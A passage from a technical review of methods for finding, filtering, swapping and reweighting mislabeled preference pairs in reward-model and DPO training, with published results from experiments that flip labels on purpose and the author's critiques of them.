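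In the mixed dataset, the model never gives either answer in a close pair a probability above 0.65. No close pair reaches the threshold, so the estimate comes entirely from the clear pairs. Of the 1,000 pairs, 200 have wrong labels, but the method removes only 50 pairs. All 50 are mislabeled, so an audit of the removed pairs would show perfect precision even though 150 wrong labels remained in the data.

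When opinion is divided, the method instead overestimates the number of errors. The model gives the majority preference a probability of 0.6, which passes the low threshold of 0.52. The method then flags every label that favors the other response, even though the annotators recorded their preferences correctly. A high estimated error rate can therefore mean that there are many errors or just that the labels are hard to predict. A model that does no better than guessing produces an estimate near 50%.

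Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method can find label errors exactly even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, provided those probabilities stay on the right side of the method's thresholds. But the proof still assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class, which for pairs means that easy and close comparisons have the same error rate. Wang and colleagues tried traditional noisy-label methods on preference data and concluded that these methods were a poor fit because they typically assume that errors don't depend on the individual example.

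### Signals from the course of training

Another way to deal with memorization is to record how the model scores each example throughout training, not only at the end. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) computes the average probability the model gives each example's recorded label across all passes over the data, and how much that probability varies. Examples with a high average are easy to learn. Those with a low average and little variation are hard to learn, and those with a lot of variation are ambiguous to the model.

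Their test on WinoGrande comes closest to preference data, since the model chooses between two ways of filling a blank in each item. They flipped 1% of the labels and retrained. In a balanced test, the average probability alone then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while the variation reached an F1 score of only 70%. The test was easy because they had flipped only examples that the model found easy to learn.

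They then applied the resulting classifier to the original labels. It flagged only 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. Removing the flagged examples from WinoGrande made little difference to performance, which is unsurprising given how few there were.

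Examples with a low average can still be useful. Models trained on only the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% for models trained on the full dataset. They did worse on WinoGrande itself, scoring 77.9% compared with 79.7%.

Pleiss and colleagues propose the area under the margin, which is the margin averaged over training. Margins from a single pass are too erratic to separate clean from mislabeled examples consistently, but the running averages separate them after the first few passes. Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the first cut in the learning rate, when the network starts to settle and memorize.

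To choose a cutoff, they move a random sample of images into an extra class. The network can learn this class only by memorizing individual images, so the moved images have margins like those of mislabeled images. They count any other image as mislabeled if its average margin is at or below the 99th percentile of the moved images' average margins. A second run moves a different sample, so that the images moved in the first run can be checked too. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the photo collection, this method removed 13% of the images and lowered test error from 33.0% to 31.8%.

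The cutoff can't be applied directly to preference pairs, because a reward model can't use a third label. Flipping a random sample of pairs is an imperfect substitute, because some flips would correct labels that were already wrong, a problem the invented class avoids. The original cutoff also works poorly when a class's wrong labels are always the same, for example when mislabeled birds are always labeled as dogs. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong in this way, cleaning lowered test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while training on just the correct labels gave 10.8%. Errors in preference pairs always follow this pattern, because a pair has only one possible wrong label.

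| Signal | Training required | Source of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-fold probability | One model per fold | Average confidence |
| Cartography's average probability | One run with several passes over the data | A classifier trained on planted flips |
| Area under the margin | Two partial runs with several passes | An invented class, unavailable for pairs |

Reward-model training often lasts only one or two passes, which leaves few losses per pair to average. But during the first pass, the loss just before each update comes from a model that hasn't yet trained on that pair, so it provides a held-out score without extra computation. This score is least reliable for the earliest pairs, because the model has learned very little by then.

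In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) drew a similar map of preference pairs from the mean and variance of each pair's loss. They trained reward models on subsets half the size of the dataset, then used those reward models to train language models, which GPT-4 judged. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the language model based on low-loss pairs won 40.7% of its comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the one based on the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. On the harmlessness data, the win rates were 64.3% with low-loss pairs and 40.3% with the full dataset.

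The high-loss group did worse than the full dataset on both. But on harmlessness, even the model based on high-loss pairs won more comparisons (34.0%) than it lost (20.0%), which would be odd if most of those labels were backwards. Many of them may have been correct but hard to learn. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) suggests that length is one reason for such difficulty. In Anthropic-HH, the pairs that were hard for a 2.8-billion-parameter model to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. The paper measured difficulty by how strongly the reference model favored the rejected response at the outset.

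*Two Minds Better Than One* also warns that a model choosing its own training pairs by loss keeps the ones that fit its current mistakes. It proposes having two reward models pick low-loss pairs for each other. Having one model filter for itself gave the worst results of the variants tested. The exchange takes less compute than cross-validation, but it doesn't produce out-of-fold scores, because either model may have already trained on a pair before scoring it.

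### Applications to preference datasets

There is little published evidence for confident learning on preference data. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, ran Anthropic's dataset through Cleanlab's commercial product. In one pair they found, the rejected response explains how to make a piñata, as the user asked, and the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. They report many more pairs in which the chosen response describes the subject without answering the question. The post, which advertises the product, shows that the tool can find real mistakes, but it gives no error rate, human check of the flags or retraining result, so it doesn't show how often the flags are right.

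*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for five datasets to motivate a different training method.

| Dataset | Entries | Share flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic-HH | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two figures should not be read as error rates. Pan and colleagues have a model judge each response without seeing the alternative, so a good answer that lost to a better one may look mislabeled. Anthropic-HH labels are hard to predict even for models that compare both responses. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, an ordinary reward model agreed with only 68% of the labels on held-out pairs. Pan and colleagues' figure for Anthropic-HH is also well above the 25% of pairs in which Yeh and colleagues'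 panel preferred the rejected response. Their estimate for SHP, which derives its preferences from Reddit votes, is close to what guessing would produce.

A related audit, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets for training harmless language models. Those labels record whether a comment or conversation is unsafe, which an annotator can judge without comparing two responses.

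## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Deliberately flipped labels can test how cleaning affects training, as well as how accurately it flags errors. Researchers flip a known share of the labels, clean the data and train a model on the result. They compare this model with one trained on the flipped data without cleaning, which shows how much damage the flips do, and one trained on the original data, which shows how much of that damage a perfect filter could undo.

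Most methods tested this way use small-loss selection, which depends on catching wrong labels before the network memorizes them. Cheng and colleagues based RIME, their robot-training method, on earlier findings that deep networks learn general patterns before they fit noise. Selection errors can reinforce themselves, because a model that drops a correctly labeled pair doesn't learn from it, so the pair's loss stays high and the model drops it again.

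Co-teaching, a 2018 method for noisy labels, trains two networks at once and has each select low-loss examples for the other to train on. The networks start from different random weights and make partly different mistakes, so one network's selection errors are less likely to reinforce themselves.

### Filtering and swapping on simulated robots

RIME has only one reward model and limits selection errors in other ways. In the main experiments, a scripted teacher compares short clips of a robot's behavior. It marks the clip with the higher total true reward as preferred, then flips that label with a fixed probability. These flips are therefore the only errors in the data, which isn't true of any language dataset.

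Each time the reward model updates, RIME sorts all the pairs collected so far by their loss:

1. It trains on pairs below a lower threshold with their recorded labels.
2. It swaps the labels of pairs above an upper threshold of about 6.9 and trains on those too.
3. It leaves out everything in between, although those pairs can return at a later update.

The upper threshold is fixed. The lower one moves, and equals

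$$-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}+\beta_t s,$$

where $\rho$ is the highest loss among the pairs used in the previous update and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The terms in $\rho$ come from the bound on how low a flipped pair's loss can be. The last term adds tolerance. As a robot learns, its new clips look less like the old ones, so even correct labels can have high losses. The multiplier $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1, which makes the filter stricter over time.

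RIME's lower threshold eventually settled at a loss of 0.97 on a walking task and 0.71 on a button-pressing task, which correspond to label probabilities of 38% and 49%. On the button-pressing task, RIME was by then in effect dropping pairs with negative margins.

Early selection errors are the most dangerous because the reward model has learned almost nothing by then. RIME therefore starts training the reward model before any comparisons arrive. The robot explores on its own, guided by a score for reaching unfamiliar states, and the reward model learns to predict that score. This warm start also lets the robot keep everything it learned while exploring, whereas PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on, resets part of the learner when exploration ends.

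Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks at five error rates of up to 30%. The table shows averages over the five rates, with ten runs at each.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Total reward | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | Total reward | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | Total reward | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | Success rate | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | Success rate | 19% | 52% |
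| Hammer | Success rate | 26% | 42% |

These averages don't show how quickly performance falls as errors increase, because both methods received at least twice as many labels once the error rate reached 20%. Cheng and colleagues also tested four of the tasks with a constant number of labels, running each setting five times.

| Task | PEBBLE, 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | RIME, 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
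|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 749 | 490 | 230 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 292 | 171 | 125 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press | 93% | 22% | 18% | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer | 37% | 20% | 16% | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME did far better than PEBBLE with 20% of labels flipped, but at 30% it fell slightly behind on Quadruped and well behind on Hammer. Doubling the number of labels restored its lead on Quadruped (301 against 165), and quadrupling it did the same on Hammer (59% against 9%). A filter that discards many pairs needs enough good ones left. More labels helped much less at higher error rates. On Walker with 40% flipped, ten times as many labels raised RIME's score only from 498 to 555.

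Removing parts of the method shows where the gains come from. These results are for 30% flipped labels, with the larger number of labels.

| Version | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Filtering and swapping, no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start and swapping, no filtering | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and filtering, no swapping | 693 | 51% |
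| All three | 741 | 80% |

Filtering mattered most overall, but on Walker it did little without the warm start, which fits the idea that early selection errors accumulate. The evidence for swapping is weaker because results varied widely between the five runs. Swapping added 48 points on Walker (standard error about 97) and 29 percentage points on Button Press (standard error about 18).

A much simpler filter also did well. Cheng and colleagues gradually increased the share of high-loss pairs dropped at each step until it reached 30%, the share of labels that were flipped. This filter scored 295 on Quadruped and 74% on Button Press, close to RIME's 301 and 80%, but RIME was clearly ahead on Walker and Hammer. Label smoothing was hardly better than doing nothing.

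### Two reward models that choose for each other

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues propose Collaborative Reward Modeling, which applies the exchange from co-teaching to preference pairs and adds a curriculum. Before each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs by margin, from largest to smallest. Within each batch, each of the two reward models picks the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to train on. The models keep 80% of each batch when 0% or 20% of the labels are flipped, and 70% when 40% are flipped. The sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level, so that neither passes on many bad choices. After training, the researchers keep the model that does better on held-out pairs.

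Because the method drops the same share of pairs from every batch, it trains on at least 70% of the pairs even in the last batches, which consist mostly of pairs with low margins. It also drops some pairs from the first batches that the models already order as labeled. A single loss cutoff for the whole dataset would do neither.

Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets with flipped labels. They tested the models on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

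| Training data | Test | Method | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Held-out pairs | Standard | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Anthropic-HH | Held-out pairs | Collaborative | 72.4% | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| Anthropic-HH | RewardBench | Standard | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Anthropic-HH | RewardBench | Collaborative | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | Standard | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
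| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | Collaborative | 73.6% | 71.7% | 64.1% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | Standard | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | Collaborative | 86.2% | 78.8% | 69.4% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 9.9 points on RewardBench for models trained on Anthropic-HH with 40% of the labels flipped. But the gain was 11.1 points with no labels flipped, so removing planted errors can't be the main reason for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original data contains many unreliable pairs. That may be part of the explanation, but the curriculum alone produced about two thirds of the full method's gain. A single model trained on the sorted data, with no filtering, reached 73.7% with no flips and 71.5% with 40% flipped.

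The exchange without the curriculum, which is essentially co-teaching, scored slightly higher, at 75.1% and 72.3%. A model that filtered its own training data scored 71.2% and 67.6%, still above the standard model. The paper reports identical RewardBench scores, overall and in every category, for the standard model trained on unflipped Anthropic-HH and the one trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, so one set is probably a copying error.

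Results on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully curated dataset, are better evidence that the method counteracts flipped labels. The method raised the score by only 2.3 points without flips but by 9.4 points with 20% of the labels flipped.

The averages also don't show that the collaborative model did worse than the standard one on difficult pairs. Among the models trained on Anthropic-HH with 40% of labels flipped, the collaborative model scored 86% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 72% for the standard model. On the hard chat questions, it scored 35%, compared with 44% for the standard model, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

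Because Zhang and colleagues had planted the flips, they could also check directly whether the flagged pairs were mislabeled. With 40% of labels flipped, they looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss after training. Planted errors made up 83% of these pairs when ranked by the collaborative model's loss and 78% when ranked by the standard model's. Deleting them would cut the error rate among the remaining pairs from 40% to about 11% and 15%, respectively. The standard model's loss is therefore already good at detecting random flips.

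The share of pairs to drop depends on the error rate, which is unknown in a real dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, dropping 40% of each batch instead of 30% lowered the RewardBench score from 77.2% to 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the pairs to estimate the rate.

### Correcting labels with a few clean pairs

PerpCorrect estimates the error rate from the scores themselves and swaps labels instead of dropping pairs. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, published in 2024, base it on perplexity, which is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. Text that the model finds unlikely has a high perplexity. The score for a pair is

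$$d=\log \mathrm{PPL}(x,y_c)-\log \mathrm{PPL}(x,y_r),$$

and a high value means that the model finds the chosen response less likely than the rejected one. Unlike DPO's implicit margin, this score uses no reference model and averages over length.

An ordinary language model's perplexities have little to do with human preferences, so at first $d$ looks the same for correct and flipped pairs. Kong and colleagues therefore first train a helper model with DPO on about 50 pairs they know are correct. After that, $d$ tends to be negative for correct pairs and positive for flipped ones. Swapping a label reverses the sign of $d$, so they fit two mirror-image bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, one centered at $-\mu$ for correct pairs and one at $\mu$ for flipped pairs. The relative size of the curve for flipped pairs gives the error rate $e$.

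The method swaps the labels of all pairs beyond the point where the curves cross,

$$d^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

At this point a label is equally likely to be right or wrong, so PerpCorrect applies the break-even rule for swaps, using an error rate estimated from the data. Swapping works better when the curves are further apart. If 20% of labels are wrong and $\mu=\sigma$, it lowers the error rate only to about 11%. If $\mu=2\sigma$, the error rate falls to about 2%.

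To push the curves apart, Kong and colleagues retrain the helper model in rounds. Each round adds more of the lowest-scoring pairs with their labels unchanged, and more of the highest-scoring pairs with their labels swapped. They then use the scores from the round in which the overlap between the curves implies the fewest remaining errors. But co-teaching was meant to avoid this kind of self-selection. Training a model on its own confident choices will separate the curves even if some of those choices are wrong, so a small overlap doesn't prove that the labels are right.

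Kong and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than ordinary DPO and two versions of DPO with a noise-corrected loss when they tested it on Llama-2-7B with between 10% and 40% of labels flipped. Random flips suit the method especially well because they make the scores of mislabeled pairs a mirror image of the scores of correctly labeled pairs, as the method assumes. If annotators mostly make mistakes on close pairs, the scores of mislabeled pairs will cluster near zero instead.

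### Changing the loss as well as the data

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, argue that the DPO loss is a poor basis for filtering, since it pushes hardest on the pairs whose labels the model disagrees with. They add a second term to it:

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\left[\ell(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\right].$$

The added term inside the brackets can't exceed $\alpha$, and it flattens out at very negative margins, where the model strongly favors the rejected response. With $\alpha=14$, the value used in the main experiments, pairs with margins near zero get the strongest push.

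| Implicit margin | Push under DPO | Push under ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

ROPO alternates between training with this loss and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep the prompts of the dropped pairs, it has the model write new responses to them. It pairs each new response with one of the two original ones, labels the original as better, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. This assumes that the original responses are better than the model's own, which becomes less safe as the model improves.

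In a test on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, pairs with deliberately flipped labels made up 60% of the top fifth of pairs by ROPO loss, but only about 34% of the top fifth by DPO loss. The DPO figure is also much lower than the 78% Zhang and colleagues found with a standard reward model. The two tests used different data and cutoffs, but the gap suggests that high loss may be a weaker sign of a flipped label in DPO than in reward-model training.

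Liang and colleagues trained models with both methods and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with reference responses. The table gives the win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model and data | Method | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
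| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, TL;DR | DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, TL;DR | ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Liang and colleagues' ablation suggests that changing the loss helped more than filtering, although they call filtering the most effective part of the method. For Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering then raised it to 88.1%. With 20% flipped, changing the loss added 1.4 points and filtering added 0.6. Generating new pairs helped most when no labels had been deliberately flipped.

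A later comparison was less favorable to ROPO. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to reward models and trained them on Anthropic-HH. RewardBench accuracy was 72.5% without flips and 72.9% with 20% of labels flipped, both well above the standard model. With 40% flipped, it fell to 51.3%, compared with 64.4% for the standard model. Their formula for this baseline contains only ROPO's loss, so they may have tested it without the filtering and the new responses. ROPO was also a competitor to their own method. Still, the result shows that the loss alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Its gradient is small on pairs with very negative margins, so a model that has learned the wrong order may be slow to correct it.

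### How many flips a reward model tolerates

These methods would matter less if ordinary training could tolerate random flips. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested four base models on four datasets and reported that reward models were largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels had been flipped. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a share of its best accuracy on that dataset.

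| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a model's best accuracy is 70%. If it keeps 90% of that, its accuracy falls to 63%, and it loses about a third of its gain over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, its accuracy falls to 55%, and it loses about three quarters of that gain. "Unaffected" is therefore too strong, at least for Llama-2 7B on Anthropic-HH.

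Models do tolerate some randomly flipped labels, because accuracy depends only on which response they rank first. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a response that people prefer 80% of the time will win 62% of the recorded comparisons. A model that fits those labels perfectly becomes less confident but still ranks the preferred response first. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, the models' probabilities moved towards 50% as the share of flips rose.

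In newer experiments by Zhang and colleagues, standard models varied widely in their tolerance of flipped labels. Flipping 20% of labels lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on held-out Anthropic-HH pairs and 5.3 on UltraFeedback. The model trained on Skywork-Reward lost 14.4 points on RewardBench. Flipping may do more damage in cleaner datasets because models trained on them start with higher accuracy.

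Reward model accuracy can also understate the harm to the language model trained with it. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model had a win rate of 74.3% when its reward model was trained on clean labels and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. With the noisy reward model, the language model also drifted further from its starting point, and its quality, as judged by a separate reward model, began to fall late in training. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it can find and exploit errors that rarely show up in a fixed set of test pairs.

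### Errors that random flips leave out

Unlike random flips, annotators' mistakes probably concentrate on close pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* notes earlier findings that people agree less when two responses are similar in quality. Loss is also least reliable on those pairs, as a theorem by Liang and colleagues shows. Take one correctly labeled pair and one flipped pair, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the true probabilities that people prefer the better response in each. The correct pair is certain to have the lower DPO loss only if the model's probabilities are within

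$$\frac{1-2e}{2}\left(P_1+P_2-1\right)$$

of those of the best-fitting model. With 20% of labels flipped, this allows an error of 0.27 if people prefer the better response 95% of the time in both pairs. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the allowance shrinks to 0.06, which is hard to meet partway through training.

Detection rates from random flips can overstate how well a filter catches annotators' mistakes. For example, in a dataset where half the pairs are clear and half are close, a filter might catch 90% of the wrong labels on clear pairs but only 40% on close ones. If experimenters flip 20% of labels at random, the filter catches 65% of the flipped labels. If annotators instead mislabel 5% of the clear pairs and 35% of the close ones, the overall error rate is still 20%, but the filter catches only 46% of the errors.

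Missing an error on a close pair may do less harm, though, because the two responses are almost equally good. Habits that annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers, are a bigger concern because they push the model the same way in thousands of pairs, while random flips partly cancel out.

Cheng and colleagues tested one systematic error, using a scripted teacher that gave too much weight to the end of each clip. With this teacher, RIME scored 952 on Walker, almost the same as its 959 with correct labels. But PEBBLE also did fairly well, scoring 763 compared with 877 with correct labels, so this error was much milder than a high rate of random flips.

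They also had five students with no knowledge of robotics compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Each student labeled clips for both methods without knowing which had produced them. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, although in the scripted tests RIME had failed on Cheetah at the same error rate. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the students' mistakes may have been less damaging than random flips, for example if many involved clips of similar quality.

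## Experiments on weighting pairs instead of deleting them

A filter has to keep or drop each pair, although its evidence is rarely conclusive. Reweighting avoids that choice. With a weight $w_i$ for each pair, the training loss becomes

$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell(m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Deleting a pair is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. No positive weight can relabel a pair, because the loss $\ell(m)$ always pushes the margin $m$ up and the weight only changes how strongly. Relabeling requires a different loss, $\ell(-m)$.

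The following table shows the upward push on the margins of three pairs. The first two labels are correct and the third is wrong.

| Treatment | Clear pair, margin +2 | Close pair, margin 0 | Mislabeled pair, margin −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight of 0.1 on the third pair | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Every weight equal to $\sigma(m)$ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Third pair deleted | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |
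| Third pair relabeled | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Weight of −1 on the third pair | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.88 |

With equal weights, the mislabeled pair supplies 59% of the total push. Giving it a weight of 0.1 cuts its share to 12%. Weighting each pair by the model's own probability for its label cuts that share to 23% without flagging any pairs, but also halves the push from the close pair. In both cases, the mislabeled pair still pushes the model in the wrong direction. A negative weight reverses the push, but the reversed push is strongest when the model already assigns high probability to the reversed label, so the loss can decrease without limit.

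Positive weights can still correct a model when similar pairs have conflicting labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives the weights this would take. If a share $\eta$ of people truly prefer response A to response B, but a share $q$ of the recorded labels favor A, the weights need the ratio

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B}=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

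Suppose 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped. Then 74% of the labels favor A, and those labels need about 3.2 times the weight of the others to recover the 90% preference. The formula can't be used in practice because it requires $\eta$, which training is meant to find. Most pairs also have only one label, so any correction depends on the model generalizing between similar pairs.

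### Learning the weights during training

The same paper proposes PACMR-DPO, which learns the weights by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains the language model on the weighted DPO loss. The outer problem trains a small network that sets each pair's weight from its implicit margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards. Earlier methods of this kind tuned the weights on a small set of trusted pairs. PACMR-DPO instead tests whether the model's preferences survive a rewording of the prompt:

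1. It translates the prompt of a training pair into Chinese and back into English, and leaves both responses unchanged.
2. It takes the response that the model prefers under the original prompt as a provisional label, provided the model's probability is at least 60%. The recorded label plays no part.
3. It computes the model's loss on that provisional label under the translated prompt. This is the outer objective.

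To connect the two problems, the method finds the direction $d$ in which the outer loss rises fastest. It then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ slightly forwards and backwards along $d$ and compares each training pair's loss at the two points:

$$c_i\approx\frac{\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon d)-\ell_i(\theta-\epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}.$$

If $c_i$ is positive, training on the pair also lowers the outer loss, so the network learns to give such pairs more weight. It learns to give less weight to pairs with negative $c_i$.

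The researchers trained Llama-2 7B on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. It saw the two responses in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives each method's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Data | Method | 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
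|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | rDPO | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 |
| TL;DR | Dr.DPO | 44.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 |
| TL;DR | Fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ | 44.3 | 53.0 | 36.5 |
| TL;DR | PACMR-DPO | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| TL;DR | Same network, tuned on trusted pairs | 41.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Anthropic-HH | rDPO | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Anthropic-HH | Dr.DPO | 40.1 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| Anthropic-HH | Fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ | 45.0 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
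| Anthropic-HH | PACMR-DPO | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
| Anthropic-HH | Same network, tuned on trusted pairs | 41.0 | 59.0 | 22.9 |

In every setting, two further baselines, label smoothing (cDPO) and a DPO variant called IPO, lost to ordinary DPO more often than they beat it. rDPO corrects the loss for a known flip rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate. Dr.DPO gives high-loss pairs less influence. With the setting used here, its weights are proportional to $\sigma(m)$, so it differs from the fixed weight only in normalization. Yet the two differ by up to 5 points on Anthropic-HH, so gaps of that size may mean little, especially with one training run per setting. PACMR-DPO is clearly ahead of both only on TL;DR at 40% and Anthropic-HH at 30%. None of the baselines deletes pairs, so the experiment can't show whether weighting works better than deletion.

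The learned weights also separate flipped from correct pairs less well than the win rates suggest. The average final weights and the flip rates together show how much of the total weight still went to flipped pairs.

| Data | Labels flipped | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
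| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Anthropic-HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Anthropic-HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Anthropic-HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

On Anthropic-HH with 40% of pairs flipped, the weights barely distinguish flipped pairs from unflipped ones, so the 24-point lead over DPO probably has another cause. The lead was largest with 30% flipped, where weighting only modestly reduced the flipped pairs' share.

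The provisional labels are a plausible reason for the weak separation. The researchers checked them with a model trained on unflipped data. At the 60% threshold, the labels covered 71% of TL;DR pairs and 56% of Anthropic-HH pairs, and matched the original labels 83% and 76% of the time, respectively. A model trained on flipped labels would presumably do worse. Translation reversed the preference in only 6% and 3% of the covered pairs, so much of the outer objective may reward the model simply for becoming more confident. With 20% of TL;DR labels flipped, raising the threshold to 70% cut the lead from 47.6 points to 34.3, well below Dr.DPO's.

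Tuning on trusted pairs was no better overall. But the trusted sets held only 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for Anthropic-HH, and the researchers cleaned them by swapping labels that three language models unanimously rejected. So we can't tell from this comparison how well a large set of human-checked pairs would work.

### A separate error rate for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose, estimates a flip probability $e_i$ for each pair. A logistic regression computes it from the lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards of the two responses. These features stay the same if the responses trade places, so $e_i$ measures how error-prone a pair is, and the language model's own probability $p_i$ for the recorded label has to supply the evidence about which response is better. Training on

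$$-\log\left[(1-e_i)p_i+e_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

multiplies the ordinary DPO push by

$$w_i=\frac{(1-2e_i)\,p_i}{(1-2e_i)\,p_i+e_i}.$$

When the model gives a label a probability of 0.12, the weight is 1 at $e_i=0$, 0.26 at $e_i=0.2$ and zero at $e_i=0.5$. At $e_i=0.8$ it is −0.10, which pushes the model towards the opposite preference. This push fades as the model comes to agree with the reversed label, whereas the push from a fixed negative weight does not.

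In tests on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.1 8B, the method ordered 78.8% of clean test pairs correctly with 20% of the training labels flipped and 78.9% with 40% flipped, while DPO fell from 73.9% to 65.0%. But Xu and colleagues used another logistic model to choose which labels to flip, swapping every pair above a cutoff. Errors that follow such a rule are much easier to undo than random ones, even though the estimator saw only the length features. A test on the original labels, which is more relevant to real mistakes, used the much smaller Pythia 1B. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate of the model's responses stayed at about 67%.

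### Matching labels with similar responses

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which assesses a label partly by the labels and scores of similar responses. It uses optimal transport to match recorded labels to the reward model's current predictions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance between label $t_i$ and prediction $\hat s_j$ is small if the two agree and the responses behind them are similar.

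Ordinary transport has to move all the earth, so even a wrong label must go somewhere and influence training. SelectiveRM moves only a share $\kappa$ of it. For $N$ responses, it finds the plan $T$ that minimizes

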